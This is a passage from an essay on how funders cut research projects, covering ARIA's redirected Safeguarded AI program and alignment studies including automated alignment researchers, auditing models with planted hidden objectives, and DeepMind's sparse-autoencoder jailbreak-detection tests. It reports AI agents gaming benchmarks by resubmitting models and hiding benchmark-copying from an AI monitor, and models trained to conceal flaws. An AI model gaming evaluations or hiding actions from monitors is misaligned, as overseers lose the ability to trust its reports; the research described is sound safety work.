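A related complaint is that ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public can't use the Act to demand a list of the projects it has ended. DARPA is subject to the American equivalent. ARIA replies that transparency and accountability are central to its approach. It publishes its planned purchases, contracts and payments every quarter, along with the business interests of its directors and board members. These records show where money goes, but they are a poor way to find cuts, because payments to a team stop whether ARIA ends a project early or the project finishes.

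Exploring Climate Cooling, a program on deliberate ways to cool the planet, is controversial for a different reason. Opponents fear that such research will weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that small outdoor experiments will lead to large-scale use before the public has agreed to it. ARIA's general answer is that research at the edge of the possible often begins before society has reached a consensus, and so needs a highly responsible approach. It has appointed ethics advisers, who also help to select projects. An ethics committee of its board met twice in 2025–26. People can still request information about ARIA's environmental impact under separate environmental rules.

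These safeguards address the risk that an experiment does harm. They do less for people who think the research itself makes attempts to cool the planet more likely. Those people find a project that passes its gate more worrying than one that fails, so better milestones wouldn't settle the disagreement.

### Working without a single customer

ARIA has no equivalent of DARPA's military customer. A brain implant may need hospitals to adopt it, AI hardware needs technology companies to buy it, and a climate warning system needs governments to act on it. At each gate, a Programme Director has to judge demand as well as the science, and may have to ask different people each time.

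ARIA tries to fill the gap with nine Activation Partners, organizations that help research teams build prototypes, start companies or find investors. One of them, Fifty Years, has supported 86 scientists and engineers, who have founded 26 companies and raised more than £7.5 million. That averages about £290,000 a company, which is enough to get started but far less than a large defence contract can provide. ARIA is also creating the post of Chief Translation Officer to help put its discoveries to use. Fisher, who became chief executive in February 2026, previously led DARPA's Information Innovation Office.

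She has much less history to draw on at ARIA than she had at DARPA. ARIA made its first program awards in 2024, and its first seven programs are due to run for three to five years.

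## The redirection of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

In 2025 ARIA dropped an £18 million award that it had planned for Safeguarded AI, one of its first programs. It had not yet signed a contract, so the cut does not show up among its active agreements. ARIA published an interview in which the Programme Director described how the cut happened, which is more explanation than funders usually give.

### A gatekeeper for AI

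ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the software engineer who designed and directed the program, wanted AI to meet safety standards like those in nuclear power and passenger aviation, with a limit on the probability of harm, according to TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). He told TNW that the big AI companies' methods rely on finite samples and do not guarantee how a system will behave once deployed.

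If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a failure rate below one in a million with that confidence, they would need to run about three million tests with no failures, and even then the result would cover only situations like those tested.

Dalrymple's alternative was a "gatekeeper", which would allow an AI's work to be used only with a proof that the risk is small enough. One of ARIA's suggested uses was balancing an electricity grid. An advanced AI might do this more cheaply than people, but nobody could be sure that it would never cause a blackout. Engineers and AI assistants would first write a mathematical model of the grid, including their uncertainty about demand and weather. They would then add a safety specification, for example that the chance of a blackout in the next hour must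 stay below one in ten million.

A more powerful AI, locked inside a secure computer, would then write a control program for the grid and a proof that the program meets the specification. A small, trusted piece of software would check the proof, and if it held, the control program could run. If a safety check failed, a simpler backup controller would take over.

The grid operator would not have to trust the AI that designed the control program, because software can check a proof wherever it came from, but she would have to trust the model of the grid that the proof relies on. If the engineers forgot to include in that model that ice can stop wind turbines, a blackout could still happen even if the proof were flawless.

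### Three areas that needed each other

ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. Researchers in the tools area would build the languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects in this area, on subjects from probability to category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. ARIA wanted the teams to produce a single shared definition of the languages, so they were not competing with each other.

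The machine-learning area would adapt leading AI models to four jobs: writing models of the world, reasoning consistently from them, checking that a plan is safe, and training control programs. ARIA also wanted to show that control programs with proofs could beat those without them on both performance and robustness. That would address the program's main economic question, since sceptics could argue that AI required to prove it met a safety specification could never compete with ordinary AI, even if people managed to write such a specification for the real world.

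The applications area would try all this in particular industries. ARIA originally planned to start this area last, but moved it forward after feedback so that its teams could tell the other teams what they needed (ARIA, 2024). By April 2025 the area had nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

These were parts of a single system, and ARIA's schedule linked them closely. The machine-learning organization was to approve the requirements for the software tools in May 2026 and take over maintaining the tools in autumn 2027.

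### The planned gates

ARIA planned to fund machine learning in two stages. In its call of 2 April 2025, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), it offered £1 million, split among up to five teams of one or two people, for three and a half months of work. It would then give £18 million to a single organization to run the whole area from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Only a non-profit could hold the award, because ARIA thought the resulting AI could do harm in the wrong hands.

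The seed teams had to produce only an application for the larger award, although the arrangement looks like a seed stage followed by a scale-up. They did not have to train a model or prove anything about one. The application could run to 50 pages, with up to 40 on the organization's structure, finances and security and up to ten on the research. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Teams without seed money could apply as well, under the second call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), which ARIA issued on 25 June.

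ARIA said it would judge applicants on their ability to do the research, their plans for the organization, their motivation and the benefit to Britain. It warned that it might fund nobody if no team gave it enough confidence. Two of the technical questions, but none of these criteria, concerned what AI companies might achieve in the meantime. Applicants had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did each of the four jobs, and forecast how their own figures would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI.

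The applications area also had a decision point in July 2026, when ARIA would choose two to four industries in which teams would build full products by the end of 2027.

### How ARIA dropped the award

Applications for the £18 million were due on 1 October 2025. Around that date, Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, the program's Technical Specialist, and Ant Rowstron, then ARIA's chief technology officer, that ARIA would more likely than not select no team. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple recalls in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the interview of 28 November, that this had not occurred to him. He quickly agreed, as did Ilan Gur, then the chief executive.

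His reason was that frontier models, the leading models from AI companies, would soon have many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for, so funding a team to spend two years developing them now seemed much less valuable.

Dalrymple cited METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR gives models software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations.

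METR's later *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) shows roughly how large the surprise was. It estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. If horizons had doubled every seven months, roughly METR's average since 2019, GPT-5's would have been about an hour. METR has since cut its figures for recent models by up to a fifth, which still leaves GPT-5 near three hours.

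Over a two-year award, the time horizon would grow about elevenfold if it doubled every seven months, and about 300-fold if it doubled every 89 days, which is METR's estimate for the period since 2024. Nobody knows whether the faster rate will last until the end of 2027, but a team starting in 2026 would have had to stay ahead of it.

METR measured software tasks, though, and ARIA needed AI that could write proofs and describe power grids. METR's results extend more plausibly to proofs, because software can check each attempt. An AI that succeeds half the time would produce at least one correct proof in five independent attempts 97 per cent of the time, and the software could identify it. There is no such checker for a description of a power grid. If an AI proposes five models of how the grid behaves, engineers still have to find out which of them, if any, is right.

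Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, in SoTA Letters, cites more direct evidence about proofs from a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Off-the-shelf models wrote code with a valid proof for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. But people had already written the specifications, so the benchmark tested only part of what the machine-learning area was meant to do.

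### The rest of the program

In early 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the applications area. ARIA had wanted to use it to show AI companies a safer way to sell access to powerful AI, in which customers would get only solutions with guarantees instead of chatting with the model. This made sense on the hypothesis that companies might decide not to offer their riskiest models openly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page states that progress since then has falsified this hypothesis. "Falsified" seems too strong, because companies decide model by model what to release and could hold back the next one.

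ARIA let the first-phase teams finish and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. The others lost their chance of a scale-up for reasons unrelated to their work. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it works.

Dalrymple then chose to become the program's Technical Advisor, and Ammann replaced him as Programme Director. She had helped run the program since before its launch, so she brought more continuity than fresh judgement of the original plan.

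In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis published in May 2026, Ammann says that ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools area. She says the program changed direction because AI is progressing quickly and because governments now seem less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should work only through gatekeepers. The original program was meant to help build that agreement. The new one aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't break into.

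ARIA also renumbered its technical areas (TAs), so "TA2" means different things in documents from before and after the change:

| Area | Original label | Label since May 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | TA1 | TA1 | Larger budget and wider scope |
| Machine learning | TA2 | none | Cancelled after the £1 million seed stage |
| Applications | TA3 | TA2 | First phase continues, second phase gave way to cybersecurity |

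ARIA expanded its work on the tools even though AI agents may soon be able to write such software themselves. Dalrymple argues that better models make these tools more valuable. AI companies want hard tasks on which to train their models, and a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of test cases. A dedicated team that adapted models to write proofs would have competed with those companies, but the companies can use a good proof checker. That is a reasonable basis for cutting one area and expanding the other, provided that the companies adopt ARIA's tools.

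### Eight cybersecurity projects

On 20 May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for teams to build important software and prove it secure with the help of AI. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, started a similar program at DARPA called HACMS, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built flight-control software with mathematical proofs of its security, and expert attackers failed to break it.

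The obstacle has been the labor required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or one to two lines per person per working day. ARIA wants to know whether AI can reduce that labor enough to make verification practical for ordinary software.

The gates differ greatly from those in the machine-learning area. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes projects that run in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and proving something, an independent group spends a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week studying the results and agreeing its next target with ARIA. ARIA published the criteria it will consider, including how precise the specification is, how well the software resists attack and whether anyone is likely to use it. It set no pass mark, so the cycles seem better suited to changing a project's direction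 than to ending it.

ARIA is now funding eight projects with £22 million, slightly more than it first offered. The projects' targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. If the projects started on schedule on 1 September, the first attacks are due in mid-October 2026. ARIA still accepts applications and reviews them every quarter, but says it may make no awards in a given round.

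### The case for stopping

ARIA may have avoided a loss like Joshua Elliott's at DARPA, where a general-purpose model replaced most of the language software he had funded. ARIA had spent at most £1 million when it saw a similar risk, while Elliott had spent $10 million or more.

A simple calculation supports the decision. The award would have added something only if the team succeeded and the frontier models didn't provide the same capabilities anyway. If s is the team's chance of success and d is the chance that frontier models get there without it, then

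chance that the award makes a difference = s · (1 − d).

Suppose s is 40 per cent. If d is 20 per cent, the award makes a difference 32 per cent of the time. If d rises to 80 per cent, this falls to 8 per cent, even though the team is just as good. The true figure would probably be lower, because a problem that the frontier models cannot solve is likely to be hard for the team too.

Dalrymple also cancelled a central part of a program he had designed himself, which program managers and investors find difficult to do. He did so only after a colleague suggested it. He had been ready to run the whole selection even though he expected to choose nobody, which shows how easily a process continues when nobody questions it.

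The seed projects contributed little to the decision, since METR would have published its measurements whether or not ARIA had paid any teams. ARIA benefited from not having committed the £18 million yet, but it would have had the same advantage if it had spent nothing on seed projects.

### The case against the way ARIA did it

ARIA would not have learned about progress elsewhere from go/no-go milestones, just as Elliott could not have. But a funder can also decide in advance which outside events would make a plan pointless. The battery manager, for instance, could announce that she will stop the whole program if ordinary lithium-ion storage falls below $100 per kilowatt-hour.

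ARIA could have set a similar test, because it had asked every applicant to measure off-the-shelf tools on the four jobs. It could have ruled out an award if, for example, those tools already came halfway to the applicants' two-year targets. Instead it reserved a general right to fund nobody, and linked that right to doubts about the teams. Dalrymple's reason for ending the competition was that he doubted any team was needed. Applicants who spent months on their proposals could not have known that this doubt would end it, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the decision came from new evidence and how much from a change of mind.

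"More likely than not" also allows a substantial chance that Dalrymple would have selected a team. If he thought there was a 60 per cent chance that he would select nobody, there was a 40 per cent chance that he would find a team worth £18 million. He doesn't say whether the applications had arrived when ARIA stopped. If they had, reading a handful of them would have taken little effort, and if they hadn't, waiting a few days would have taken even less. ARIA did save the applicants some interviews and free the money sooner, but those gains are small beside a 40 per cent chance of a good project.

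These accounts all come from ARIA's own staff. The funded teams, who know what they had proposed and how their figures compared with off-the-shelf tools, might judge the decision differently.

### The questions ARIA set aside

If frontier models acquire the four capabilities, testing the gatekeeper becomes cheaper, but a team would still need to model a real grid or supply chain, get an AI to design a control program with a proof, and compare the result with a system that has no proof. The machine-learning and applications areas were supposed to do this together, but ARIA has cancelled one and turned most of the other towards cybersecurity.

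The cybersecurity projects test an easier claim, because engineers can describe exactly what a program should do with the data it receives. That is far harder to do for the weather or a hospital. ARIA also limits the claim to attacks that work by sending data to a system, which excludes phishing, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers. ARIA estimates that attacks relying on none of these account for 30 to 40 per cent of the global cost of cyberattacks. Even for those attacks, Ammann warns that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that these remain hard to get right for a real system.

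ARIA also gave up an experiment in governance. It had wanted to test whether a non-profit with strict security and a public-interest board could hold powerful AI capabilities, and most of the application dealt with that question. If the companies supply the capabilities instead, they also decide who may use them.

The new program also depends more on other people's alignment research. The original plan allowed for an AI that was unsafe to use directly, because it would stay contained and proofs would check its work. Proofs still provide much of the protection in the new program, but people will work with fleets of AI agents on models and specifications, where a proof can't catch every mistake. Ammann's open questions include whether alignment methods will keep working as AI advances, and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

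She still hopes to move on to the original applications in energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and may open another call in 2027. But the program ends that December, so new teams would have a year at most.

Dalrymple expected many of the missing capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help. That forecast is easier to check than most reasons for a cut, and some of the evidence since then supports it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons. Ammann reports that the Lean FRO team used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proofs, to rewrite a widely used compression program and prove that the new version always recovers the original file.

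Both results concern software. Evidence that general models can describe a power grid well enough to support a safety guarantee would matter more, because the proof checker can't provide it. ARIA could run the latest models on the four jobs once a year and publish the scores. If the models were still doing badly at modelling the world by the end of 2027, that would be a good reason to think ARIA had stopped the machine-learning work too soon.

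## Early signals in alignment research and the cuts made on them

ARIA dropped its £18 million award because of what AI companies were doing, and its seed teams' results played almost no part. Most funders of alignment research, however, will have to judge an approach by its own results. They can look at how a method scores on a safety test, whether it finds a planted flaw, whether it beats a cheap alternative, whether a theorem holds, or what experts think of the approach. Some of these signals cost a few dollars and arrive within an hour, while others take years.

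### Benchmark scores

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring a model's answers. For example, a benchmark might contain harmful requests and be scored by how many the model refuses. Testing a small model on a few hundred cases takes minutes.

A model's score on a safety benchmark can rise for reasons unrelated to safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this happens. It used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, to calculate the single combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation and served as each model's capability score. The paper then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks.

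Scores on two common tests of alignment with human preferences rose with general ability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so MT-Bench tracked general ability at least as closely as one ability test tracks another. Ren and colleagues called presenting such gains in capability as progress on safety "safetywashing".

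A benchmark like this can still measure something people want, but a funder can learn little from it about an approach. Suppose one seed team's refusal rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent after it switches to a newer model, and another team's rises from 60 to 75 per cent because it changes how it trains the old one. The newer model may account for the whole 20-point gain, and that model would have been released without the funder's money. A low correlation doesn't guarantee quality either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero.

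The obvious remedy is to compare the same model before and after a team works on it and check that it hasn't become less useful. Anthropic published a large experiment of this kind in August 2026.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do the research. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattering agreement with the user, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results with each other. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

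The measure was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that resists 40 per cent of attacks before training and 70 per cent afterwards has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not win by improving only one.

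On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. In a separate check, an AI auditor invented new scenarios and held conversations of up to five turns with each model, and the treated models behaved better in almost every case. But when the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

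The unseen tests were necessary because the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, by the same arithmetic as picking the best of several seed projects. Reporting the best score from many trials overstates how good the method is, and the overstatement grows with the number of trials. A funder should therefore always check the winner on a new test.

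Some of the agents tried to exploit this. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of a benchmark into their training data while trying to hide it from the AI monitor that checked their code. None of these cheats became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

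The treated models also got worse at following precise instructions. Their scores fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. The check for lost ability did not flag these drops because its test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. A funder who read only the safety scores would miss these drops.

At $4 an hour for each agent, the 48 hours cost at most $960 for each failure, plus the graphics processors. That is less than a human researcher would earn in a day at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. With seed projects this cheap, a funder could test hundreds of methods, and the quality of the test would be the main limit on choosing which to cut.

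But she might not get hundreds of different approaches. On flattery, 98 per cent of the agents' methods had the model learn from its own unflattering answers, and on power-seeking, 95 per cent trained the model to prefer one answer over another. The agents followed whichever method dominated the literature. Most of a portfolio like this could fail for the same reason, because so many of its projects share an approach.

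Chen and colleagues also tested a harder case, having a weaker model improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that version's score on the automated audits to 65 per cent. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but it is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks because the agents were optimizing the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

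Anthropic makes the models that did this research, so independent groups should repeat it. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that people already know how to measure. They warn that some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and a test of that would take far longer than half an hour. If so, researchers will get far fewer quick signals on hard problems than on easy ones.

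### Looking for a planted flaw

Some alignment researchers try to find a model's flaws rather than fix them. Benchmarks help them little, because nobody can count the hidden flaws a tool has missed. They therefore plant a flaw in a model and test whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of people to work out what was wrong with it. Three of the four succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result was striking, but four teams are too few for comparing methods, and people who know the answer can't repeat the exercise.

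AI investigators can repeat the auditing game as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave one the same model that the human teams had faced. It found the hidden goal 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it became fixed on an early guess. When they ran many investigators in parallel and pooled the findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

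Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models with planted flaws so that researchers could compare tools properly. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to programming problems it can't solve. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The team then trained the models, by a weaker or a stronger method, not to admit to the behaviour.

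The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. In every run it could chat with the target, and in most it also had one extra tool. It stopped after writing 25,000 tokens, or something under 20,000 words, and made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is generous. With 13 set-ups and 16 runs for each model, the comparison took more than 11,000 runs. Some of the results, averaged over all the models:

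| What the investigator could use besides chat | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in which the target continues plain text instead of answering as an assistant | about 35% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated audit | 30.9% |
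| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The two rows on text completion should worry anyone who cuts projects after one test. The idea is the same in both, but without a helper the investigator never used the tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A funder who had tested only the version without a helper would have concluded that text completion adds nothing and dropped what turned out to be the best tool. The AI Cyber Challenge had a similar problem, because a team could lose because its disk filled up as easily as because its method was poor.

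The results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the flaw. When the target had learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the average success rate across all the set-ups was 51 per cent. With example conversations and the stronger training, it was 22 per cent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two points, including the one that had reached 87 per cent on the easiest models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that nobody knows which kind of model resembles a future one that went wrong by itself, and they advise testing tools on many kinds.

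Audits have already missed real flaws. After reviewing cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. These should catch the same problem if it recurs, but they may miss problems nobody has anticipated. Planting flaws to test auditors has the same limit, because someone has to think of each flaw first.

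### Theorems and expert opinion

Theoretical research gives far fewer signals. Even a correct theorem may be about the wrong thing, and that question usually takes years to answer.

For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the longest-running alignment non-profits, named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of 2020. Cartesian frames, by Scott Garrabrant, is a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how to reason when every hypothesis one has considered may be false. MIRI valued infra-Bayesianism mainly because it seemed to apply to many separate puzzles. A program manager could turn that into a milestone by listing the puzzles at the start and counting how many the theory resolves. The count would show whether the theory is fruitful,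 but not whether it will ever help anyone build a safe system.

In practice, funders of theory have to rely on experts, whose opinions are quick and fairly cheap to get. The best test of how good those opinions are would be to record experts' ratings of many alignment projects at the start, then compare them with what the projects achieved years later.

Chen and colleagues ran something like a miniature version of this. They asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, all of whom had published on at least one of the ten failures, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. They received 30 ideas for seven of the failures and implemented each one faithfully. On three of those seven, no human idea improved the benchmarks without failing the check for lost ability. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one. Giving the agents a human idea to start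 from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to the researchers, who got one attempt and no feedback, while the agents saw their scores after every trial and kept the best of about 150. But a funder reading a proposal also has to guess whether an idea will work before anyone has tried it. The experiment suggests that even specialists guess poorly on a small, well-defined problem, and that a cheap trial can be worth more than another reviewer. It is much weaker evidence about ideas that take ten years to test, for which no cheap trial exists.

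### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Some cuts in alignment research have rested on a direct comparison with a simpler method. The best-documented example is Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list by adding up a few patterns from a large dictionary:

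activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with nearly all the f's equal to zero.

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Interpretability researchers hoped that each pattern would match one concept that people can understand. For a while, much of the field's effort went into sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind explain that nobody could tell whether an SAE had found the concepts a model uses, because nobody knows what those concepts are. Researchers mostly measured how accurately SAEs rebuilt the activations and how few patterns they needed. The DeepMind team decided that if SAEs were ever going to help with the big questions, they should already be able to do something useful that simpler tools could not.

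Smith and colleagues chose the task of recognizing harmful requests, including ones disguised by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. They compared the SAE with a simpler method, a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and compares the sum with a threshold. They trained both methods on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others with different sources and disguises. They expected the SAE to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

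Instead, the probe was almost perfect. Even on the unfamiliar set, it would score a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one about 999 times in 1,000. A classifier that used a single SAE pattern couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 patterns could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also lost relevant information, since a probe that used the rebuilt activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

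Smith and colleagues write that this alone wouldn't have changed their plans. But around the same time, other groups had found that SAEs did badly at steering models or removing knowledge from them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) had compared SAEs with simple classifiers on many datasets. SAEs sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of simple methods brought no consistent gain. The DeepMind team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, people would not have to look so hard for a task where they win.

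The SAEs did help the team find mistakes in its data, for instance that the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team corrected such differences before training the probe, so the SAEs contributed to the near-perfect score of the probe that beat them. Researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs on a task about biological misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that a future kind of SAE may be useful even if the current kind isn't, and that people with a promising direction have good reason to continue.

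Smith and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves. In hindsight, they were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a probe at this task, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If so, the test couldn't distinguish a bad tool from a good one. Before running a test, a funder can ask whether a perfect version of the method would pass. If the answer is no, or nobody can say, then failing the test is only weak evidence against the method.

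Later work has mostly supported the decision. Because the true features of a real model aren't known, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial data set with known features for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of them. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, SAEs helped little on any type of model. They did help with one behaviour, hostility to AI regulation, which the investigator found in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs and only 1 of 16 without. But with three other tools, the investigator found it 14 or 15 times.

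The team handled the cut well in other ways too. It kept its researchers, who moved to other interpretability problems, such as comparing a model before and after training. It also kept SAEs as a tool and said it would resume research on them if it found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if there were real progress on their known defects. And it applied the lesson to its other work. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the team gave up trying to understand models completely and now judges its work by practical tasks tied to safety goals. This makes its projects easier to compare, but a method that needs ten years before it can beat others on any practical task would do badly.

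### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI has cut its technical research twice, neither time because of a test. From 2017 it worked mainly on finding new foundations for AI, so that developers would not have to rely on training methods they don't understand, and it kept most of this work secret. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that he and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

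Soares did not know whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory itself. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new experiments. MIRI stopped the research partly because its leaders thought advanced AI might arrive before work this slow could finish, even if the work was sound.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. According to its strategy update (MIRI, 2024), its leaders had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they had been surprised by how seriously politicians and the public took the danger. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and that better technical arguments for regulators were needed more than better messages for the public.

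In June 2024 MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant. In its newsletter, MIRI (2024) praised the team's work and gave the same reason, that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected results in the time available. MIRI considered keeping the team as a semi-independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against it.

A judgement like this depends mostly on a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Suppose a theoretical program has a 5 per cent chance of success each year. It has a 79 per cent chance of finishing in time if advanced AI is 30 years away, but only a 37 per cent chance if it is nine years away. Nine years was the median forecast among MIRI's researchers in late 2023, and the organization no longer thought 30 years likely. The value of the research can therefore fall by about half even if no one learns anything new about the research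 itself. A funder who expects advanced AI later than MIRI does should hesitate before copying its decision.

A commenter on the strategy update raised a different objection, estimating that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same background ideas. Their failure is weak evidence that the problem is hopeless, because conceptual advances often show no visible progress until they arrive, as with Einstein's in 1905. This is a good reason to fund more people with different starting points, but a poor reason to keep funding any particular team, since nearly every unsuccessful theorist could make the same argument and a funder who always accepted it would never stop funding anything.

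A MIRI employee, speaking personally in a comment on MIRI's (2025) fundraising appeal, called the research push of 2020 and 2021 absolutely the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. The same employee thought the Agent Foundations work had been an obvious success, because others now use many of its ideas. MIRI ended that work anyway, because it thought too little time was left.

The cut also did not end the approach, because the researchers planned to continue independently. A supporter who was helping them find a legal home thought they might be better off outside an organization that had lost faith in the work, while another asked how they would make a living. In biology or engineering, a team that loses its host may lose its laboratory, but theorists need little more than salaries. Small grants could sustain such an approach, much as they might have done for neural networks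 in the 1970s.

### Who decides

Research leaders made these cuts, and no outside funder set conditions the work had to meet to continue. DeepMind's team reviewed itself. At MIRI, two senior people lost hope in the work that was cut. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023, aiming to solve alignment in four years, and disbanded it in 2024 after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power. The disbanding is not evidence of whether the team's ideas were good.

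The way MIRI was funded may explain why its funders played so small a part. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, about $0.9 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1.1 million from others, and spent a little over $7.4 million. When MIRI announced that its main research had largely failed, it also thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for a new award of $563,000 to support research "going forward". The fund backed the institute and its people, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute backs scientists, and left them to choose a new direction.

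This lets researchers admit failure without losing their income. Soares could write frankly in 2020 partly because the next year's budget didn't depend on the project he was giving up. A team with a go/no-go milestone would have had more reason to claim steady progress for another year.

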